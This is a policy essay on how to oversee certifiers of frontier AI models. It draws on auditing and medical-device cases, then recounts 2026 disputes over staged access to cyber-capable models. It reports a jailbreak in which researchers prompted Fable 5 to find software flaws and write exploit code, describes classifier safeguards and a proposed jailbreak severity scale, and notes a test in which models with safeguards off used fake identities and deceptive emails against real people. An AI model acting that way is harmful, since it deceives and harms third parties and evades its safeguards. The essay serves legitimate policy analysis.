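Officials can judge a certifier by what its clients' models did after it approved them. They can also check whether the evidence it had when it signed was good enough to support its conclusion.

Judging a certifier fairly by outcomes requires a reliable count of incidents and a way to trace each one to a particular version of a model. It also requires knowing how heavily people used each model, since more use creates more chances for something to go wrong, and whether the certifier had assessed the kind of harm that occurred. Catastrophes are too rare to judge a certifier by, but smaller incidents may be common enough to help. If a certifier's clients kept having break-ins of a kind that it had ruled out, it would have to explain its judgement. But small incidents are an imperfect guide to large ones, because a model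 that leaks customer data is not necessarily able to design pathogens.

To judge a certifier's work, a reviewer needs records made at the time, because someone who writes the file after an incident already knows which test mattered. The records should show what the certifier asked for and received, which tests it ran, who on its team disagreed, and why it reached its conclusion. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, similarly argues about the FRONTIER Act that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

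The reviewer also needs an agreed standard of careful work, which frontier testing only partly has. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed standards for AI audits go out of date so quickly that a standing board should keep revising them. Such a board would also make reviews of certifiers fairer, because a reviewer could judge a 2027 audit by the standards of 2027 rather than by what testers learned later.

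### Ways to find an error

In a back-check, someone else repeats part of a certifier's work to see whether the first result holds. Independent teams did this in Gujarat when they repeated a random fifth of the auditors' pollution readings. With AI, a second team could rerun some of the tests and rescore some of the transcripts. It would need access to the same version of the model, so the developer would have to preserve it. METR's investigators had no such access to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Back-checks are good at catching sloppy or invented results but poor at catching a badly designed test, because the second team would repeat the same design.

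An inspector can instead read the certifier's files and check whether they support its conclusion. This doesn't require access to the model, and it can reveal weak reasoning that a rerun of the tests would miss. For example, a team might have tested a model without error but then drawn a conclusion about safeguards it never examined. But an inspector who has only the files may not notice that a record is false.

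A review after an incident can go much deeper, because people will usually cooperate and the reviewers know where to look. The main problem is that this knowledge can also distort their judgement. Once a model has helped someone attack a water company, a decision not to test it on water systems looks foolish, even if it was reasonable with only four days for testing. One precaution is to give the reviewers files from several assessments without telling them which one preceded the incident. They would probably guess which it was, since there are only about five leading developers, but they would at least have to apply the same standard to every file.

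If two certifiers assess the same model and reach different verdicts, either one is wrong or they measured different things, and a licensing body should want to know which. This warning sign is easy to spot, but only if the licensing body sometimes sends two certifiers to the same developer.

Complaints from insiders can reveal problems that all of these checks would miss. In 2017 the accounting firm KPMG learned from someone inside the firm that former staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator of auditors, had brought it secret lists of the audits due for inspection. KPMG staff had used the lists to improve their files before the inspectors arrived, so reading the files would not have exposed the scheme. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in training exams. California's new register will take complaints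 about AI auditors, but a tester whose manager has told her to drop an awkward result will use it only if she knows it exists and believes that complaining won't end her career.

### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would be a non-profit with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Until it exists, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on the quality of AI audits.

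Every year, the PCAOB inspects accounting firms with at least 100 listed clients, and it inspects those with fewer at least once every three years. The law requires it to publish a report on each inspection, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a critical essay on the latest results.

According to PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), inspectors chose 64 of KPMG's audits to review. They picked 48 because of signs of risk, such as difficult accounting, and 12 at random so that the firm could not predict the selection. A team that studies emerging problems chose the other four. The inspectors then read part of each file, usually the hardest part. They had no direct access to the client's managers or books.

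The inspectors found serious deficiencies in eight of the 64 audits. A deficiency is serious if the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, even if the opinion was correct. The inspectors classified none of the eight opinions as incorrect. The PCAOB therefore judges an auditor mainly on whether its work supported its opinion. An AI certifier could likewise be at fault for declaring a model harmless after a day of testing, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

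Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
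| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

In 2025, inspectors found serious deficiencies in eight of the 60 KPMG audits they reviewed, or 13%. This rate can't be applied to all of KPMG's audits, because all eight were among the 48 that inspectors had chosen for their risk. They found no serious deficiencies in the 12 chosen at random, but that sample is small. If 22% of ordinary audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would still contain no deficient ones about 5% of the time (0.78¹²). Inspectors also read only part of each file, so they may have missed problems in the rest.

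The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable between firms or years, because the mix of audits it reviews differs. The samples for the smaller firms are also small. Inspectors reviewed 29 BDO audits in 2025, so one audit moved BDO's rate by more than three percentage points.

The sharp fall in 2025 is nevertheless unlikely to be due to chance. CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the odds of random variation producing the Big Four's improvement at about 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year, rather than 8%. The essay suggests that the regulator has become more lenient. Since President Trump returned to office, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB also published no study explaining the improvement,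 although it had published one the year before.

The firms have a different explanation. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, also calls the lower rates a sign of meaningful progress, but cautions that they are not a comprehensive assessment of any firm. The longer record gives the firms some support. The Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), so 8% is less extraordinary than it looks beside the 2022 and 2023 figures. Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps the draft reports confidential, including any findings the board removed from them.

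An AI regulator could avoid some of this confusion by publishing results for its random sample separately, keeping the rules for choosing that sample fixed for several years, and reporting how many draft findings it dropped and why.

According to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council*, the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspections to shift their focus to each firm's system of quality control, with reviews of individual audits serving as "validation, rather than the core emphasis". Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the SEC approved changes to the underlying rule on 2 November. This approach makes some sense for a firm with hundreds of clients, since fixing one bad procedure can improve every audit. It would suit frontier AI badly, because a certifier with three clients produces so few files that an inspector could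 read them all, and well-written procedures are no evidence that anyone followed them when a developer was in a hurry.

### When two certifiers disagree

When two certifiers disagree about whether a system has a dangerous ability, a regulator should usually become more worried about the system, because testers probably miss real abilities more often than they report ones that don't exist. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is unsafe, and two certifiers then assess it independently. If each wrongly passes 10% of unsafe systems and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, a split verdict is equally likely whether the system is safe or unsafe, so the regulator's estimate should stay at 20%. If each instead wrongly passes 30% of unsafe systems and wrongly fails only 5% of safe ones, they will split on 42% of unsafe systems and 9.5% of safe ones, so a split should raise the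 estimate to about 53%.

The two certifiers should start by exchanging evidence, including their logs, settings and scoring rules. The government institutes that tested Llama found their coding errors this way, and it requires very few resources. Confidentiality can hinder this exchange, so the access agreement should permit it in advance. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the version of California's AB 1405 introduced in 2025 would have let an enrolled auditor share a client's confidential information with another auditor for professional consultation, and with organisations that carry out peer review.

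If the two certifiers still disagree about a fact, such as whether the model can complete a certain attack, a third team can test it. The licensing body should choose that team, because the developer has a stake in the result. Both certifiers should agree beforehand on what result would change their minds. The third team should try to reproduce the worrying result before it runs its own test.

More testing won't help if the certifiers agree on the facts but not on how much risk is acceptable. One may think that a filter that blocks 98% of dangerous requests is good enough, while another thinks that determined attackers will try a hundred times. The dissenting certifier should publish its reasons next to the majority view. The licensing body or another public authority should then decide whether the developer may release the model, because it can at least answer to voters for the risk it accepts.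 Until it decides, the stricter verdict should apply, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days so that officials cannot block a release by doing nothing.

### Appeals

Certifiers will sometimes fail a safe model, which could cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer should be able to correct factual errors in the report, and to appeal if the certifier tested the wrong version, departed from its approved method, or had a conflict of interest. An appeal should not succeed merely because the developer hired an expert who would have judged the model more leniently.

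Certifiers need a similar right to challenge the body that judges them. An accounting firm receives a draft of its inspection report and has 30 days to challenge the findings with the PCAOB's board. It then has up to 30 days to ask the SEC to review the final version. The SEC is supposed to intervene only if a finding is "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means it has no reasonable basis. SEC officials described this test in May as a "high hurdle", according to a memo by the law firm King & Spalding (2026). In the same memo, as quoted by CLS Blue Sky Blog, King & Spalding tells firms that there has never been a better time to challenge findings.

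The legal test had not changed, so the lawyers' optimism presumably came from the change in leadership. Any appeal body for frontier AI should therefore give its members fixed terms and publish every change it makes to a finding. It also needs a rule on whether a developer can release a model during an appeal. The developer could reasonably go ahead if the dispute is about paperwork, but should wait if a certifier has found that the model can help with a nerve agent.

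### Penalties and the chance of getting caught

Most errors should be corrected rather than punished. A certifier that discovers a mistake should withdraw or amend its finding and tell everyone who relied on it. The PCAOB puts some pressure on firms by publishing its criticisms of their quality controls, which are otherwise confidential, if they don't fix the problems within 12 months. PCAOB (2026) lists two firms that had criticisms published for this reason. This is a good idea, but a year is too long in frontier AI, where a developer could release several models in that time relying on the same faulty method.

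A licensing body can suspend a certifier that does not improve, or end its licence. These threats are real in accounting. In November 2026 the PCAOB carried out the largest mass revocation of registrations in its history, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026). Fines and lawsuits can add to the cost. Whether all this discourages a certifier from being lenient depends on a simple condition:

chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from leniency

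Suppose a certifier expects to earn another $2 million from a developer if it overlooks a problem.

| Chance of detection | The loss must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $40 million |
| 10% | $20 million |
| 40% | $5 million |

The chance of detection is the chance that somebody reviews the assessment multiplied by the chance that the reviewer spots the problem. If officials review one assessment in ten and notice half of the bad ones they review, they detect 5% of all bad assessments. If they review half and notice 80%, they detect 40%. With 15 frontier assessments a year and an invented cost of $100,000 per review, reviewing half would come to about $750,000 a year. That seems well worth spending if it reduces the necessary penalty from $40 million to $5 million.

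The threat of losing its licence may be a weak deterrent for a small certifier. If the developer is its only client, losing the licence would cost it the same $2 million in fees that it risked losing by being honest, so the threat works only if detection is certain. A certifier with ten such clients would lose $20 million, so a detection chance just above 10% would be enough to deter it. Barring the individuals who signed the report from the profession would strengthen the deterrent, since they may value their careers more than they value the firm.

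Fines have the same limit. A certifier worth $3 million can lose only $3 million, whether the fine is $5 million or $40 million, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 67% to deter it. Many of the best frontier testers are small non-profits in roughly this position.

One solution is to have the certifier deposit a $5 million bond before it starts work and forfeit it if a tribunal finds that it acted dishonestly or with gross carelessness. At a 40% chance of detection, the expected loss would roughly cancel out the $2 million gain. But if the money could have earned 8% elsewhere, the deposit costs the certifier $400,000 a year, about what a limited audit brings in. A bank or insurer could guarantee the bond for a fee, and would then have a reason to look closely at how the certifier works. A public fund might have to help good non-profits that could not get a guarantee.

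Insurance is better at compensating victims than at deterring certifiers. If a policy pays everything above the first $250,000, a certifier with a 40% chance of detection expects to lose only $100,000 of its own money, far less than the $2 million it might gain. The insurer can restore some deterrence by raising the premium or refusing to renew the policy. Insurers commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so victims in the worst cases might receive nothing from the policy.

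The condition has a gap, because it ignores careful certifiers who get punished by mistake. Let p be the chance that a lenient certifier is punished, q the chance that a careful one is, L the loss and G the gain. Leniency stops paying only if:

(p − q) × L > G

If regulators punished certifiers only after catastrophes, p would be 1% and q 0.1% per client per year in the example of the strict and lax certifiers. The loss would have to exceed $220 million to cancel out a gain of $2 million. File inspections and back-checks can make the difference between p and q much larger, so much smaller penalties would be enough. This arithmetic assumes that the certifier weighs its gains against its expected losses. Better training and methods would do more than any fine to prevent honest mistakes.

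### What courts asked of TÜV Rheinland

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world until 2010, when French authorities established that it had filled them with industrial silicone. PIP became insolvent, and thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified PIP's quality system. TÜV was a "notified body", a private certifier chosen by the manufacturer to check whether products such as medical devices meet EU rules.

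TÜV announced all eight of its visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000 and argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. The second reasoned that certification did not exist to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious.

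Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU court what the rules required. The EU court answered that a notified body had to be alert and, once there was evidence that a product might break the rules, take all the steps necessary to find out. It had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or read business records. The court also held that certification was meant to protect patients, but it left each country to decide when patients could claim money from a notified body. The EU rules required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but the court said this did not by itself give patients a right to compensation.

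French courts were more willing to find TÜV liable. In 2013 a court in Toulon held it liable regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, as National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* explains. An appeal court reversed that judgment, but in 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned the reversal. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019), the court reasoned that TÜV's French affiliate should have investigated further because it had stated that it checked PIP's records of raw materials. Further investigation might have revealed that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

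Later rulings dealt with who could claim and from when. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld TÜV's liability and accepted claims from 13,456 women, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected claims from another 6,205 whose documents did not show that they had the certified type of implant. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation (2023) partly annulled a different appeal ruling because its dates were inconsistent. That appeal court had blamed TÜV for PIP's use of the EU safety mark from April 2001, but had also found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that TÜV should have noticed the mismatch at an audit in November 2004.

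TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that PIP systematically hid the other gel, that TÜV's job was to check procedures and not to test implants, and that the criminal courts had found TÜV to be a victim of the fraud. The last point is true, but TÜV could still be liable in the civil cases, since a company can be the victim of a fraud that it should have noticed. The cases went back to an appeal court in Lyon. In January 2024, almost 14 years after the fraud came to light, a court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants in one set of proceedings, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). That is roughly €17,000 each. TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal.

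A frontier certifier could easily face a discrepancy like the missing gel. Suppose it reports that it has reviewed the logs of everything a developer's AI agents did. The logs cover 40,000 runs, but the computing records in the same folder imply about 100,000. On the reasoning of the EU and French courts, once the certifier had claimed to check the logs and held conflicting figures, it would have had to ask about the other 60,000. It would not have had to search for hidden runs without any reason. Its records should show when it first had both figures, because the French rulings suggest that its fault would start from that date.

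### The weight of an audit in court

In California, an injured person is more likely to sue the developer than the certifier. SB 813 covers claims that someone's development, modification or use of AI caused harm. According to the text on GovBuddy, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a claim. A judge or jury may therefore consider the audit, but the developer does not win just because it had one.

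For example, a hospital might sue a developer after criminals used the developer's model to shut down the hospital's computers. The developer produces a favourable audit, but the hospital's lawyers point out that the auditors spent three weeks on an earlier version and never tested the filters that failed. The court can give that audit very little weight, and much more to a five-month assessment of the version the criminals used. If the auditors had warned about the filters and the developer had ignored the warning, the hospital could use the audit as evidence of the developer's carelessness.

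This rule is sensible because it gives developers a reason to buy thorough audits. However, it applies only to audits that follow a standard identified under the law, so it will have no effect until California's agency has identified some. It refers to whether an audit took place and does not specify how a court should treat the result. SB 813 also provides that failure to meet one of its standards does not create liability on its own, and it does not specify when a certifier must compensate the public.

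American courts have traditionally been cautious about that last question. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make accountants pay a lender that had relied on their negligent audit, partly because such claims might have no limit. One of the German courts that rejected Schmitt's claim had the same worry about TÜV. The worry is greater for frontier AI because one attack could injure thousands of people who had never heard of the certifier.

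### How much liability is too much

A penalty large enough to deter a certifier can also destroy it. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, of obstructing justice in the Enron investigation. The firm gave up auditing listed companies, and most of its clients moved to the other four. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing of the firm remained. There are far fewer qualified certifiers for frontier AI than there are accounting firms. Unlimited liability would probably drive out the small specialists first and leave the work to large consultancies that can afford lawyers but know less about the models.

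The certifiers that stayed might write reports that give readers very little information. An auditor who states that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen could turn out to be wrong, so a cautious one might write only that "nothing in the materials provided" suggested a problem, which is almost impossible to sue over. Fear of lawsuits could also lead certifiers to fail models that they believe are safe, because a model kept off the market can't injure anyone who might then sue the certifier.

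But without any liability, the people harmed would have no claim against a certifier that had done almost no checking. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for good-faith auditing, on condition that the auditor follows established best practices. This would protect a certifier that tested carefully, recorded its reasons and followed up warning signs, even if its judgement turned out to be wrong, but not one that skipped the tests.

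For ordinary negligence, a law could cap damages at a multiple of the fee, perhaps ten times. A certifier that charged $500,000 would then risk $5 million, which a bond or guarantee could cover. The cap should not apply to a certifier that knowingly signs a false report. After a catastrophe, a capped payment from the certifier would leave many victims undercompensated, so the developer, which decides to release the model and profits from it, should bear most of the cost. To prevent empty reports, the licensing body could require a definite answer to each question on a common form and treat evasive wording as a deficiency when it inspects the files.

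## How access to frontier models was restricted and widened in 2026

In 2026, developers made some of the decisions about who could use the most capable AI models, and federal officials made others. Certifiers had almost no say. Most cases involved staged access, in which a developer releases a model to a larger group of users, or with fewer restrictions, at each stage.

The main worry each time was hacking. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the criminals who exploit them, so developers and officials wanted defenders to have it first. They disagreed about who should choose the defenders and how long everyone else should wait.

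### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview at the start of April but did not release it to the public. It gave access to a consortium called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Anthropic said it restricted access because AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

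Project Glasswing began with nearly 50 partners, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Only organisations on an allow-list could use Claude Mythos Preview through Amazon's cloud. Priority went to companies critical to the internet and maintainers of widely used open-source software, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). This explains the choice of partners, but a company that makes software for 300 hospitals could not have used that description to determine whether it qualified.

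Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Its eventual goal was for users to safely deploy models of the same class at scale, according to a statement quoted by WaveSpeed, an AI services vendor. The statement included no date or conditions.

Anthropic widened access first by inviting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and then by releasing Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with safeguards that block or limit what it does in risky areas. The public got a model of this class about two months after the first partners did. Outsiders had tested the safeguards, but Anthropic itself judged them good enough.

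### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI instead lets the public use a model and reserves some of the model's cyber functions for people it has vetted. It started this programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February with automated identity checks for individuals, and also let a limited set of organisations use models that refused fewer security requests. In April it added more tiers and gave users in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained further for cybersecurity.

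With the next model, GPT-5.5, verified users got fewer refusals on approved tasks, but OpenAI still blocked requests that could cause real harm. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber under stricter verification and monitoring. SecurityBrief UK reports that individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on stronger account protection, while organisations could instead attest that their staff used phishing-resistant sign-in.

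Individuals can verify their identity online, and companies can apply on behalf of a team. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* adds that OpenAI may limit uses it cannot see, such as when a customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep no data. Such limits are reasonable because monitoring is one of the safeguards, but they could exclude a bank or hospital whose rules forbid suppliers from storing its data.

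Applicants to this programme at least know where to apply and some of the requirements. It is less clear what evidence separates one tier from the next, or whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to build a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models before release.

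The system has three steps. A developer can first ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this, using a classified test of cyber abilities. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. Finally, the developer and the government together select "trusted partners" who get the model early so they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

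The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those partners, not to the public. The Associated Press report *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, published in the Los Angeles Times, places the review before public release, which is true but could mislead readers about the length of the wait. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the partner phase normally comes before a wider release, so the total delay can exceed 30 days. The order doesn't limit how long the partner phase can last.

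BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an unsigned draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. OpenAI said within days that it would take part, according to Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026).

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. A company that thought the review was unfair could refuse to take part, but it could not use the order to challenge a decision in court, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

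### The order of 12 June

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power to impose a licence requirement. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner within the country as an export.

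Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. An administration official later told Axios that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" the model, or bypassed its safeguards. 9to5Mac relays this account and adds that the administration had already tried and failed to stop the release.

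The other company was Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer. Its researchers had gotten Fable 5, through prompting, to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

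Anthropic had an interest in that result, but independent security experts agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. He also thought the order would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

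The government's general concern about these models was reasonable. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key safeguards for a set of hacking tests. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including fake identities and deceptive emails, and 17 of the actions were by Mythos 5, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. But those tests came after the order and were unrelated to Amazon's finding about Fable 5. If officials had stronger evidence in June, they did not give it to Anthropic in writing.

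### How serious a jailbreak has to be

The dispute was partly about how to judge a jailbreak. Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block potentially harmful requests or answers. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, which left a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak might therefore only get the model to answer a request in that margin, such as one for ordinary help with repairing code. Other jailbreaks would unlock one dangerous task (a narrow harmful jailbreak) or a whole class of them (a universal jailbreak).

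Before the launch, Anthropic, the American and British governments and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic said none of them found a universal jailbreak. It put Amazon's finding in the mildest category and argued that if everyone had to withdraw models over such findings, nearly all new releases would stop.

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

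- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. The scale would help officials explain why one finding was worse than another. But the companies drafting it include the ones whose models it would be used to judge, and Anthropic's outline does not set a score at which a developer should withdraw a model.

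### The return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it has fewer safeguards. The government approved its return to a set of American organisations on 26 June. This order makes some sense, because vetted defenders are supposed to have the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards are meant to keep from the public.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The federal testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

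But a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic responds that the few replies that get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

The classifier was probably only one reason for the reversal. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised designated officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also cited progress in negotiations when he approved the return of Mythos 5. Outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier, the testing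 or the promises mattered most, so another developer could not tell from this case what it would have to do.

The end of the controls did not immediately restore Mythos 5 to everyone who had used it. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access to its other American and foreign partners. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, states that only American organisations could get the next version, Mythos 5.1, as of September. This is weak evidence, and it is not clear when, or whether, all the original foreign partners regained access.

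### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day the government approved the return of Mythos 5. OpenAI released its model only to a small group of trusted partners, and said the government had asked for this limit after previewing the company's plans and the model's abilities.

OpenAI's announcement described the partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government". Other accounts give officials a larger role. In *The Federal Gate*, Park quotes a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The Next Web (2026) calls this the first launch of an American frontier model under a government-managed access list. OpenAI did not publish the names of the customers, who numbered about 20, or any criteria for choosing them.

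OpenAI judged that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. But it acknowledged that the model could pose unforeseen risks, especially if combined with other tools, and gave this as a reason for releasing it in phases.

Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. OpenAI also argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners who need them. OpenAI has a commercial reason to say this, since it loses sales while it waits, but its point about defenders is fair.

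OpenAI promised general availability "in the coming weeks" and released Sol to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. No public account establishes what changed in that time. Officials might have finished a test, the partners might have reported no problems, or OpenAI might have negotiated an end to the preview.

It is also hard to say how voluntary the arrangement was. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after Commerce forced OpenAI's main rival to turn off two models, one of which was still unavailable. OpenAI would have known that refusing could harm the company, even if nobody made a threat.

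### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework required by the June order at the start of August. On 4 August it briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on the framework at the White House, but did not plan to publish it. The companies could not scan or photograph the final copy, so they rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

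Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the briefing. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source (available only through its developer's service), have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several parts of the government carry out the 30-day review, during which the model stays in a high-security environment with limited employee access and a detailed log of who uses it.

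The limit on employees could matter a lot, because the Hugging Face attack in July involved an unreleased OpenAI model. But the companies understood that they should submit models close to launch, when much of the internal use would already have happened.

It makes sense to keep the test questions secret so that developers cannot train for them, but that reason does not explain why the government would also withhold the rules on who reviews a model, who may become a partner and what happens on day 31. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted by Nolan, compared the framework to a rulebook that only the companies may read. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, called the system a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do this work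 instead.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and no public version seems to have appeared since. The White House has turned its attention to the accord that six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as an apparent shift from the June order's closer scrutiny to self-policing.

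The companies that signed the accord have since met officials and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Both deadlines concern the companies' internal controls. Reuters did not report whether a model's release will depend on an auditor's findings, or whether the 30-day review has changed.

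### GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its own Preparedness Framework. It made Astra generally available that month but limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group. OpenAI had developed a similar approach earlier in Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives a few users a model with fewer restrictions than most people get.

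Public accounts do not establish how OpenAI chose that group, how many organisations are in it, or what would lead the company to enlarge it. It is also unclear whether Astra went through the government's 30-day review. SecureBio tested the model's abilities in biology before the release, but nothing indicates that its findings determined who got the cyber functions.

Anthropic has similarly widened access. By mid-November it offered Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations through two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber functions on some less restricted models, such as Claude Opus 5.5. Defenders, who in April had to be on Anthropic's allow-list, can now apply for access, although Anthropic still decides who gets it. Using the model normally requires letting the company keep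 the data for 30 days so that it can check for misuse.

Both companies therefore now give the public a filtered model and let vetted users apply for fuller access. This is an improvement on a closed list of partners. But each company vets users by its own rules, so an organisation that passes one company's checks presumably has to start again with the other's.

### The people left out

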